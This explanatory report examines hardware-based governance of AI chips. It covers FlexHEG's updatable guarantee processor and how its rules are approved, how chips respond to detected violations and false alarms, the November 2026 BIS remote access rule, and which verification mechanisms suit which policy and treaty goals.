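| Degree | Example | What can change after sale | Who can change it | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
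| Limit cast in silicon | A slow outside link for a pod | Nothing | Nobody, except by physically editing the chip | New chips, and years of waiting for the old ones to fall out of use |
| One-time setting | A maximum pod size burned into the chip's memory | Each bit, once and in one direction | Whoever controls the programming step, usually the maker | A permanent fault in every chip with that setting, unless spare bits allow a correction |
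| Parameters changed by signed message | A limit on operations in a signed file | Numbers, within a range the designers chose | The holders of the signing keys | Little for a wrong number, but a flaw in the code that reads it remains |
| Replaceable firmware | Petrie's offline licensing | The code, as far as the existing hardware allows | Usually the maker, with its signing key | Another update, if the chip can still accept one |
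| General processor that runs new rules | FlexHEG | The rules, and who may approve later ones | The parties whose keys the processor recognizes | Another update, though a flaw or hostile rule could affect every device at once |

One-time settings often use antifuses, tiny connections that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. Because nobody can reverse the change, a designer can allow a rule to change in only one direction. For example, the maker might be able to lower a chip's limit by setting more bits, but never raise it.

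### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

FlexHEG is meant to be fully updatable. Its guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the outside world. In the version that Petrie and Aarne propose for the strongest guarantees, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through an interlock, where the guarantee processor can read and block them. The processor therefore does not have to rely on the AI chip's own reports. It also controls the keys that encrypt traffic between chips, so it can identify which chips are working together. A protected clock lets it apply date-based rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the AI chip.

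Ordinary firmware can use only the processors and measurements the chipmaker provided, but the guarantee processor would have spare capacity for future rules. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, about 0.5 percent of the GPU's work. The processor could then recompute a random sample of results to check whether the owner had described a job truthfully.

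Even so, the processor can enforce only rules about what it can observe from its position, and no update can change that. The interlock might also need new hardware as AI chips exchange data faster.

### How a new rule reaches a chip

Suppose three governments have FlexHEG devices that block training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one government wants to lower the limit to 10<sup>25</sup>. The change could go through these steps:

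1. **Proposal.** The government publishes the new firmware's source code, and the other two examine it.
2. **Approval.** Each government that agrees computes a hash of the finished firmware and signs it with its private key.
3. **Delivery.** The chip's owner downloads the firmware and signatures, or carries them into an isolated data center on a drive.
4. **Installation.** The guarantee processor computes the hash itself and counts the valid signatures, ignoring unknown signers and duplicates. It installs the firmware if there are enough signatures and the version is not older than the minimum it has stored.
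5. **Application.** When chips exchange results, their guarantee processors also exchange lists of how many operations each chip has contributed. A processor blocks any step that would bring the total above 10<sup>25</sup>.

An owner who dislikes the new limit could skip the third step. This does not matter much if the device only produces evidence, because its attestation includes the version of the rules it applied. But to enforce a limit, designers need a way to make owners update. Each version could expire after a set time, such as three months, or operating licenses could require recent firmware.

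### What early versions could do

David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally envisioned devices that would enforce agreed rules entirely on their own. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was, and built-in restrictions would prevent later updates from making the chips report this information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concluded that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, at least in early versions.

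One reason is that a chip cannot detect intent. A program that searches software for security flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to fix or exploit them. Another is that nobody could justify fully trusting a device before it had been widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations, which the original vision was supposed to make unnecessary.

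Early rules would also have to be simple. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a detailed description of a chip's operations might take 10 kilobytes per second. For a job on 100,000 chips, the combined record would grow by a gigabyte every second, too much for each guarantee processor to store. A list of operation counts would take only about 30 megabytes for a million chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest starting with rules about the number of linked chips or total operations. Rules that require checking whether a developer had used reinforcement learning, or had run a safety test properly, would come later.

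Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because data centers built between 2025 and 2030 might remain in use for AI development long afterwards. But they expected deployment to take two to four years even if the parts were easy to integrate, and longer if chipmakers had to build them into new products. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a somewhat more optimistic estimate of less than two years to design and test one version that technicians could add to existing chips.

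Petrie and Aarne describe a development program costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results into a working system.

The hardware built so far is much simpler. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, from the same month, set the end of 2025 as a target for compelling prototypes. ARIA commissioned the three FlexHEG reports of April 2025. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in theirs is the power-measuring device described earlier, which is much simpler than a device that could control an AI chip's data.

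### When training methods improve

If manufacturers built a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per training run into their chips, and researchers then halved the computation needed for a given level of capability every year, after five years a run of about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 10<sup>26</sup>. The chips would still enforce the limit, but it would allow runs 32 times larger than needed to reach the capability it was meant to prevent. Bandwidth limits have a similar weakness, because developers can learn to train with less communication.

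With FlexHEG, governments could lower the limit as methods improved. If the number of operations stopped being a useful measure, they could replace the limit with a different rule. But they would first have to agree on any change, and a lower limit would affect many more developers.

An update also has no effect on chips without a guarantee processor. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second each, 1,000 such older chips could complete the smaller run in about 90 days. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge that algorithmic progress will make these chips a growing problem whatever rules the newer ones follow.

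### When a government changes

If one government holds the only key for approving updates, its successor could use the chips against political opponents or foreign competitors. It could sign a rule that slows a particular company's models or requires the government's approval for ordinary work. If updates are mandatory, owners would have to install the rule before their current version expires or lose the use of their chips.

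A new government could not change a limit built into silicon. It could still pass laws about the chips, but it would need inspectors and courts to enforce them. A better government would also be unable to remove a limit that had turned out to be unnecessary.

### Inspection and repair

Fixed rules are easier to inspect than updatable ones. Once verifiers have confirmed that a chip's circuits match an approved design, they only need to know that nobody has altered the chip since. With an updatable device, they also have to trust the update procedure and examine every new version. Petrie and colleagues list several unanswered questions about that procedure, including how to recover from a faulty update and what to do if someone steals or deletes a signing key.

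The strongest reason for updates is that designers make mistakes. A flaw in a fixed rule may affect every chip of that model for as long as the chips are in use. Updates can fix such flaws, but an updatable device needs more complex software, which gives attackers more places to look for flaws. Aarne and Petrie warn that a firmware flaw might let one state quickly remove the restrictions on large numbers of its chips while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

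Limiting what can be updated could reduce the danger of abuse. If governments mainly expect to adjust a threshold, the hardware could accept any signed value between, say, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and no other change to the rule. A hostile government could still set an unreasonable threshold, but it could not use the hardware to single out a company or demand reports. This would handle gradual improvements in training, but not a change that made operation counts irrelevant. For a first deployment, this limited mechanism seems easier to justify than a processor that can enforce almost any future rule.

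### Several signatures

Governments could also share control of updates. Aarne and Petrie propose a small group of major states or blocs that must all sign a new rule. Unlike a refused license, a refused update does not immediately stop anyone's chips, because the old rule stays in force until it expires. Requiring unanimity makes abuse difficult, but it slows necessary changes and lets the government least worried about a risk block restrictions the others want.

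A voting system would be faster. If an update needs signatures from four of five governments, no single government can block it. But four governments could use their votes against the fifth, for instance by slowing a type of chip used mainly in that country or by pressing it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto.

The rules for changing the voting system need particular protection. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to alter the list of authorized signers, so four of five governments could remove the fifth's key unless all five had to approve that change. They also suggest that changing a number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

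### Expiry dates

Expiry dates force owners to install new rules and limit how long they can delay. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware versions might last only a month so that corrections spread quickly. Later versions could last longer once the software has proved reliable.

However, if governments could not agree on the next version, every device would stop when the current one expired. A government that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to shut down its rivals' chips.

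To prevent this, a majority of the signatories could have the power to extend the current version. If a single government had that power, it could publicly approve a stricter rule, secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of its data centers. Devices could attest which version they were running, but the government might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's signing key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs, which could expose or prevent conflicting approvals. They leave the details to further research.

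An expired device could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of shutting down completely. It might, for example, allow any work on a small cluster with slow outside connections. This would protect owners, but it would bring back the main weakness of fixed rules. If someone found a loophole, governments could not force owners to install a correction.

### Rules that can only be loosened

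A ratchet allows rules to become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest version makes updates voluntary, so owners can reject any update that adds restrictions. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting such a system after a serious AI incident. The governments would first block all computations above a moderate size, then add exceptions for work they had found to be safe.

A ratchet protects owners well against a change of government, but as training methods improve, even a strict initial limit might eventually allow dangerous models, and nobody could tighten it. Owners could also refuse an update that only closed a loophole.

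More precise restrictions on future rules would be better in principle. For example, governments might allow updates that tighten limits on training but permanently forbid updates that make chips report to an authority. To enforce that ban, a permanent layer of firmware would have to recognize every form such reporting could take, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes as probably infeasible for early devices.

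### Published code

Publishing the source code lets owners and other governments check a proposed rule before it reaches their chips. They can compile the code themselves and confirm that the result matches the firmware they are about to sign or install. They would still need evidence that the processor was built as designed, such as scans of randomly chosen chips.

A deliberate weakness in a published design can still go unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that experts from rival countries review the design together and require a justification for each choice.

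Open code can also help people evade some rules. An owner who can study a classifier can design better disguises for forbidden training. Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the classifier periodically and applying it to old records, so a disguise that worked at first might fail later. Publishing the code for a limit on total operations helps evaders less, because an owner who knows the limit still has to find a way to falsify the count.

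## What happens when a violation is detected

Designers have to choose how the hardware responds when someone seems to have broken a rule. A failed location check, for example, could add a line to a log or shut down the chip. The table lists eight responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Typical trigger | Can anyone undo it? | Whom an error harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Any unusual reading | Yes, by adding a correction | Hardly anyone, unless someone later treats the record as proof |
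| Notify the owner | A first failed check, or a license about to run out | Yes | The owner's staff, who lose time |
| Notify an authority | Repeated failures or an impossible location | Partly, because the authority keeps what it has learned | The owner, who faces an inquiry |
| Refuse new jobs | Outdated rules, or a planned job above the limit | Yes | Customers waiting for the chip |
| Slow down | An expired license or an unverified location | Yes, with a new license or a successful check | Everyone whose work depends on the job |
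| Halt until renewed | A used-up allowance | Yes, apart from the lost time | The owner, its customers and any service they run |
| Erase secrets | A breached enclosure | Only if the maker can install new keys | The owner, and anyone whose data were on the chip |
| Disable permanently | A breached enclosure | No | The owner, who has to replace the chip |

### Refusing, slowing and halting

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Interim Report* that FlexHEG's secure processor could check a description of a job before it begins. Refusing a job then delays the owner, while stopping it midway can also waste work. They also suggest that FlexHEG devices could refuse to work with devices running older rules. An outdated chip would still work alone but could not join a cluster of updated ones. They are unsure whether this would be enough to make owners update.

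Ansari reports that performance falls to 1 percent when one of RAND's licenses expires. At that speed, a 30-day training run would take just over eight years, and 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. If only one chip's license expires in a large job, slowing that chip can be more disruptive than halting it, because the other chips would have to wait for it at every step. A 10-second step could then take about 1,000 seconds until someone removed the slow chip.

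A slowdown can also be selective. O'Gara and colleagues mention limiting a single capability, such as memory transfers, and leaving the others intact.

Petrie's firmware design halts a chip when its usage allowance runs out. The design could also penalize suspected meter tampering by discarding the rest of the allowance if the chip's separate measurements of its use disagree. An honest owner with a faulty meter could recover by getting another license.

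Region locking makes the response depend on the chip's location. In the strict version that IAPS describes, the chip stops working completely if nobody can verify its location. Some printers similarly reject ink cartridges sold for another region. A milder version of the chip lock limits only some capabilities, such as the speed of the chip's links to other chips, until the owner shows that the use is legitimate. This would hinder large training runs but leave the chip usable for smaller jobs.

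### Erased keys and blown fuses

The two most severe responses are mainly for physical intrusion, because someone who gets through an enclosure may be about to copy the keys or disable the mechanism. One option that O'Gara and colleagues describe is to erase the key the GPU needs to start.

FlexHEG would erase the secrets on the secure processor and the AI chip, then blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues describe a version with thousands or millions of one-time memory bits spread through the chip. Once set, each bit disables a component, such as a multiplication circuit. Nearby capacitors store enough energy to set the bits even if an attacker cuts the power. It is unclear whether an attacker could quickly repair the damage with an automated focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits.

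Another option is to destroy the chip with heat from a thin layer of reactive material. This would disable the chip more definitively without requiring changes to its circuits, but it could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard if poorly designed.

A false alarm would then destroy a working chip. Loss of battery power also counts as an attack, so an honest owner would lose a chip left in storage until the enclosure's battery ran down.

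Suppose one chip enclosure in 10,000 triggers by mistake each year. An owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 10 a year, far fewer than the 450 that would need replacing anyway at the 0.45 percent rate mentioned earlier. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat it by disabling one. With ten sensors per chip, each with that error rate, the owner would lose about 100 chips a year.

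### A violation or missing evidence?

A failed check may mean that the verifier has detected a violation, or only that evidence of compliance is missing. Suppose a landmark server 300 km inside a forbidden country receives a chip's signed reply within 1 ms of requesting it. The chip can be at most 150 km away, even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it is in the forbidden country unless someone has copied its key. If the only reply is a slow one to a server elsewhere, the chip may be in the forbidden country, or it may be in a permitted one with a poor connection.

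O'Gara and colleagues note that a regulator could assume the worst whenever measurements cannot rule out a forbidden location. Owners would then gain nothing by delaying replies. Combined with strict region locking, however, this policy would disable chips just because their location was uncertain. Many of those chips would belong to honest owners if the distance limit were calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum. Missing evidence is therefore better grounds for questioning an owner than for disabling a chip immediately.

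Even a correctly detected event may have an innocent cause. For example, if chips in a fixed pod disable themselves when someone connects an additional chip, a technician replacing a faulty chip might trigger the same response. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a check is impossible, a mechanism that fails open lets the chip keep running, while one that fails closed stops it. Ordinary location reports fail open, so an owner can avoid them by blocking the connection. Operating licenses fail closed, so blocking the connection eventually stops the chip, but a fault at the issuer can also stop an honest owner's work.

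The embedded security blocks that Petrie proposes fail closed every time they lose power, because their allowance restarts at zero. After a power cut, every chip in a data center would need new licenses before it could work again. The owner of 100,000 chips would have to send the issuer 16 gigabytes of random numbers, or 160 kilobytes per chip.

To deal with network failures, Petrie recommends using licenses that last for days and having backup ways to deliver new ones, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. Renewing early would also help. Suppose 100,000 chips have 30-day licenses with evenly spread expiry dates, and the issuer's system fails for three days. About 10,000 chips would stop working, but none would if every owner had renewed seven days before expiry. However, someone who diverted a chip just after an early renewal could use it for 37 days instead of 30.

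A mechanism can also fail open at first and closed later. For example, after a failed location check, a regulator could repeat the check within an hour, notify the owner after a day, open an inquiry after a week, and refuse to renew the license after a month. The regulator could skip the early steps if it detected a violation.

### One hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips every day, all used lawfully, and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. The regulator would receive about 100 false alarms a day. If every alarm permanently disabled a chip, the owners would lose about two-thirds of their chips within three years.

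Temporary halts would also be very disruptive, because large jobs need many chips at once. If a job needs 1,000 chips and stops when any of them stops, the probability of an interruption at each daily check is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1,000</sup> = 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

Over a 30-day run, false alarms would interrupt the job on about 19 days. Saving the job's progress regularly would limit the lost work, but the owner would still have to replace the stopped chips or get them running again. To keep the chance of any interruption during the run below 5 percent, the false alarm rate could be no higher than about 1 in 585,000 per check.

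This calculation assumes that errors occur independently. If a network fault instead affected all 1,000 chips together on one day in 1,000, the average number of false alarms would stay the same, but the daily chance of an interruption would be only 0.1 percent. An official might also recognize 1,000 simultaneous alarms from one building as a network fault.

Real error rates are hard to find. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's later test had one false alarm, which suggests a rate of very roughly 2.7 a day for each chip, more than 2,000 times the rate assumed here. This kind of monitor is not ready to stop chips automatically.

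### Second checks, grace periods and human review

A regulator can greatly reduce the harm from false alarms by not stopping a chip at the first alarm. The table continues the example of 100,000 chips.

| Policy | Lawful chips stopped per day | Daily chance of interrupting a 1,000-chip job |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first alarm | 100 | 63% |
| Stop after two alarms with independent causes | 0.1 | 0.1% |
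| Stop after two alarms, when half of first alarms have a cause that persists | 50 | 39% |
| Allow a grace period in which owners resolve 99% of false alarms | 1 | 1% |

A second check works well against false alarms from brief faults such as network congestion, but does little about those from a cut cable or a wrongly registered location, because the chip will fail again for the same reason. A different method, such as a video inspection, would help more in those cases. Requiring two alarms can also let violations go undetected. If each check catches 90 percent of violations, two independent checks in a row will both catch only 81 percent, although a diverted chip would face more checks on later days.

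The chip keeps running during a grace period, which gives the owner time to find the fault and move the job to spare chips when convenient. But a smuggler gets the same extra time, so a regulator might allow a week for missing evidence and much less for a detected violation.

Human reviewers can consider maintenance records and explanations that an automatic check would miss. If each alarm took half an hour to review, 100 alarms a day would take 50 hours, which is six or seven people working eight-hour shifts. Automatic second checks could clear the temporary alarms and leave reviewers only the persistent ones. Human review would be too slow to stop an intruder who was already cutting through an enclosure, so tamper sensors would have to trigger a response without it, and they need to be much more reliable than an ordinary location check.

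### Remote shutdown as a target

O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks could do significant harm if critical infrastructure or essential services rely on AI. In Petrie's embedded design, an attacker could permanently disable the chips without controlling the license issuer. Destroying every copy of the issuer's private key would be enough, because nobody could sign new licenses. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places.

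Attackers could also target other safeguards. They could overload the landmark servers with traffic so that compliant chips failed their location checks, and strict region locking would then shut those chips down. An attack on tamper sensors could do lasting damage, so Petrie and colleagues require a design in which nobody can maliciously trigger the tamper response on large numbers of chips.

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it would give whoever controlled it leverage over other countries. Some proposals would divide this power among several governments, but nobody has worked them out in detail. Fudzilla reports that after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about remote shutdown, the company said its GPUs have no feature that would let anyone, including Nvidia, disable them remotely.

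One reply is that many mechanisms do not need this power. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that software that only reports a chip's location is not a kill switch, because it could not slow or disable the chip even if someone moved it. This is true of the software by itself, but if a license issuer relied on its reports, an attacker who could falsify them might still get compliant chips stopped.

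Local responses avoid part of the problem. In FlexHEG, the device applies published rules itself, and a government acting alone could not intervene in a particular chip whenever it wanted. The remaining danger is a faulty or hostile update, which is why proposals call for shared approval of updates and a permanent set of basic rules.

A graded response does less to reduce the risk from attackers if its strongest step is severe. An attacker who could reduce every chip to 1 percent of its performance would cause almost as much disruption as one who could shut them all down. Slowing the links between chips would interrupt large training runs but leave much ordinary inference unaffected. Smuggled chips would also remain useful for inference, so a government that chose this response for safety would give up some of its power to enforce export controls.

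## Which mechanism serves which policy goal

Each policy goal depends on a different fact about a chip, its user or its workload. A government that wants light controls can identify that fact, then choose the mechanism that establishes it with the least disclosure and restriction. The table lists the fact and the mechanism for five common goals.

| Goal | Fact to establish | Least intrusive mechanism | What remains unproven |
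|---|---|---|---|
| Stop diversion of exported chips | The chip is outside the forbidden countries | Delay checks by landmark servers, with random inspections | That the checks work on large numbers of AI chips whose owners want to cheat |
| Control who uses chips remotely | Who the customer is, who owns it and for whom it works | Identity checks and billing records at the cloud provider | That these checks can expose shell companies and intermediaries |
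| Check reports of training compute | How many operations went into a model | Records of chip-hours, with protected meters for the largest users | That the records are complete and the meters can resist a hostile owner |
| Verify an international agreement | Every party is keeping the agreed rule | Inspections and seals at declared sites | That no party has a secret site |
| Halt large training runs | A run is about to pass the limit | Slow links between pods, which make such runs impractical without identifying them | That developers cannot train well over slow links |

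### Chips that leave the permitted country

An agency enforcing a ban on exports to certain countries doesn't need to know a chip's exact position or what it is computing. A delay check reveals little more than the agency needs. Operating licenses could also stop diverted chips, but they would give the issuer power over honest owners too.

Without reliable checks on individual chips, an agency has to set export rules for whole countries. In November 2026, BIS added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sales to BIS. A Malaysian company that has never resold a chip therefore faces the same requirement as a smuggler's front company. Location checks could eventually help BIS treat the two differently, but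 Alpay and Alpay's tests timed replies from host machines, not from the GPUs.

### The rented server

Suppose a data center in Norway has 2,000 Nvidia H100s that all pass a daily location check. It rents 1,000 of them to a local university in March, then rents the same 1,000 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in April. The location reports are still accurate because no chip has moved, but a company that could not lawfully buy the chips is now using them.

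Such arrangements became common as the United States tightened its controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there rented computing power to Chinese companies. Renting access to chips that these companies could not buy appeared to be lawful. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud providers to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning did not impose a general ban on renting.

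### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19 and also contains the five-country requirement. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that the exporter knows will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case.

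The rule also applies after the sale. If a data center starts providing significant computing power to such companies, its owner or operator needs a license, even if the chips don't move. Data centers that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824 and the threshold corresponds to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750. In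 the Norwegian example, the subsidiary's 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, so the operator would need a license in April.

At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second each, 758 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 38 days and one of 10<sup>25</sup> in just over a year. The rule therefore allows restricted companies to rent enough computing power for substantial training. But WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the earlier AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license.

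An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A customer that rents from several unrelated providers is harder to detect, because no provider sees the total. Ansari notes the same weakness in identity checks generally, since a customer can divide its computing among providers or countries.

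Operators and exporters also have to consider whom their customers serve. A passage quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) extends the rule to customers who train models for a restricted company or provide models to one. If a Norwegian startup rented the 1,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese client, the operator could still need a license.

Exporters must obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls its customers. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale write that if the data center does not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the restricted use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) instead describes the missing information as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding.

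It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale reports that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to remote access, but the bill has not become law. In the new rule, BIS also claims that existing controls already covered some of these arrangements, for example if a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

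### What a chip could add to a customer check

The duties in the rule's summary do not depend on chip security features. The cloud provider's identity checks are the natural starting point, because a chip cannot reveal who owns the company renting it. The provider's billing records would help show whether a customer had crossed the threshold.

Hardware could help an auditor check those records. Suppose the Norwegian operator reports that the subsidiary rented 700 chips when it rented 1,000. If each chip signed a record of its working hours and the customer's account, the auditor could compare the signed records with the bills. This would make it harder to lie about the number of chips. The account name would still be only as reliable as the identity check behind it, because a smuggler who can set up a shell company in hours can also open an account in its name.

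The rule waives the license requirement if the data center provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. Detecting AI training would not be enough to determine whether a customer qualifies, because developers train recommender systems too.

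A trusted execution environment may also prevent the operator from seeing what the customer is running. The customer could let the chip attest which program it has loaded, and an auditor could examine that program once instead of monitoring all the customer's work. The auditor would still have to establish that the program only makes recommendations.

### Easier export terms for a more secure chip

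Conditional export controls, which give easier terms to chips with certain security features, change the chip maker's incentives. Without such controls, the maker would be paying for a feature that mostly benefits governments and that some customers dislike. If the feature opens or protects a market, the maker can weigh its cost against the sales gained or kept.

Suppose a feature costs $200 million to develop and drives away customers worth another $100 million in profit, but gives access to a market worth $1 billion in profit. If p is the probability that the government keeps its promise, the maker should expect to gain if:

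p × $1 billion > $300 million

The maker should therefore build the feature if it thinks the chance is above 30 percent. Competition can strengthen the incentive, because once one company's chips qualify, it may take sales from its rivals.

The recent history of US chip controls gives companies reason to doubt such promises. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, 22 months after publication. CNAS estimated that companies would need between 18 months and four years to make chip hardware secure enough, so a chipmaker could finish the work after the promised terms had disappeared. A commitment in law for a fixed number of years would be more persuasive than a rule the next official can withdraw.

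The United States already sets conditions for easier export terms, but they mainly concern procedures. A January 2026 rule eased the review of license applications for certain chips bound for China (Federal Register, 2026). Among other conditions, the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and an independent laboratory must review every shipment before export. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's shipments to customers in the United States. These conditions may prevent some misuse, but they do not reward a company for building a more secure chip.

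A government that rewarded security features would have to define them carefully, because makers would have an incentive to build the cheapest one that qualified. A maker could meet a requirement to "include location verification" more easily than a requirement to prove in independent tests that the feature could show a chip was not in a forbidden country. The government could also withdraw the easier terms from future shipments if a feature failed in use, to give the maker a reason to keep fixing it after the first sale.

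The feature also has to match the risk. A chip with reliable location checks could reasonably qualify for easier shipment to Malaysia, but not for an exemption from the remote access rule.

### Reports of training compute

A regulator can check many reports of training compute without a meter on every chip. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Reaching the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore take at least 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 1,950 chips running for 30 days. If a developer could show that it had used fewer hours on H100s and no other chips, the regulator could rule out a run above the threshold without looking at its code or data. Only developers that had used more chip-hours would need closer checks, such as signed operation counts.

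Ansari cites a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. This would work best for customers who rent all their chips from one provider because, as Ansari points out, billing records do not cover a company's own chips or combine hours from several providers.

The 2023 US executive order showed that a government can require reports from cloud providers, though it applied only to much larger clusters. Its threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second (about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic) plus a minimum network speed. Ansari cautions that nobody tested how accurate or complete such reports would be if someone tried to evade them.

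### Stopping a run before it finishes

A regulator can check a report after training, but it can halt a run only while the chips are working. Slow links between pods are the least intrusive way to intervene during a run, because they work without access to code or a decision about which jobs are AI training. They also slow other work that needs fast communication between pods.

An automatic cap on operations, such as the one Ramiah and colleagues propose, would interfere less with such work, but it needs trustworthy meters and a way to combine their counts.

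Operating licenses do not require slow links or shared counts. They could halt all work in an emergency, but only as existing licenses expired. For a single suspicious run at a known site, a court order or a call to the data center might be faster.

### Ansari's four settings

The four settings to which Ansari matches mechanisms differ in who might cheat and what the other side can do about it.

For domestic regulation, Ansari would start with the counters already on chips, because a domestic regulator can audit a company, fine it and demand its records. Under industry self-regulation, nobody can compel a company to take part, so the options are voluntary measures such as binding commitments.

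Two states cannot rely on a shared court or police force, but each can refuse inspections of its own sites unless it gets access to the other's. A treaty with many members needs equipment and inspectors that all of them trust, and members may worry that their secrets will reach more foreign governments.

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. These mechanisms include meters on chips, cryptographic proof of training, and enforcement built into the hardware. Ansari uses CNAS estimates that development and widespread deployment would take 5.5 to 8 years in total. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

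Meanwhile, the opportunity to introduce these mechanisms may pass. A few companies now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments can reach most new chips through those companies. Ansari argues that this concentration may not last much longer than it would take to introduce the mechanisms.

Treaties may not need the strongest protection against tampering. Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is the right standard, as in nuclear inspections. Such hardware suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors.

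### What a treaty could check by inspection

A treaty's rules determine how much the lack of mature hardware would hold it back. Governments could choose rules that inspectors can check with existing tools. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes several options, such as inspectors in chip factories and slow connections between pods, that rely partly on people. The table shows what inspectors could do under different rules and where new hardware would help.

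| Treaty rule | What inspectors could do | Where new hardware would help |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of chips | Count chips at factories and declared data centers | Tracking chips between inspections |
| Chips only at declared sites | Check random serial numbers against a registry | Frequent location checks |
| Limit on cluster size | Follow and seal the cables between pods | Sites where clusters change with every job |
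| Limit on operations per training run | Confirm that a site has too few chips for such a run | Sites large enough to break the rule |
| Ban on certain training data | Examine the code and data | Checking them without revealing them to inspectors |

Running at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1,000 H100s could perform at most about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year. If inspectors could confirm that a site never had more than 1,000 H100s and had no other AI chips, they could rule out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations there within the year. They would not need meters, but they would have to check that the site was not working with other sites on a longer or larger run.

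Counting chips is not enough for the largest data centers, because these data centers could easily exceed the limit. The jointly controlled FlexHEG devices that Aarne and Petrie propose could be useful there, because inspectors would not have to reconstruct every job. Inspectors would still have to check older chips and early versions of the devices.

Neither approach can verify a site that nobody has declared. Besides intelligence and whistleblowers, Ansari mentions infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared data centers by their heat. The strictness needed for checks at declared sites would depend partly on how many operations a secret site could perform, because detecting very small violations would help little if a government could hide a much larger one elsewhere.

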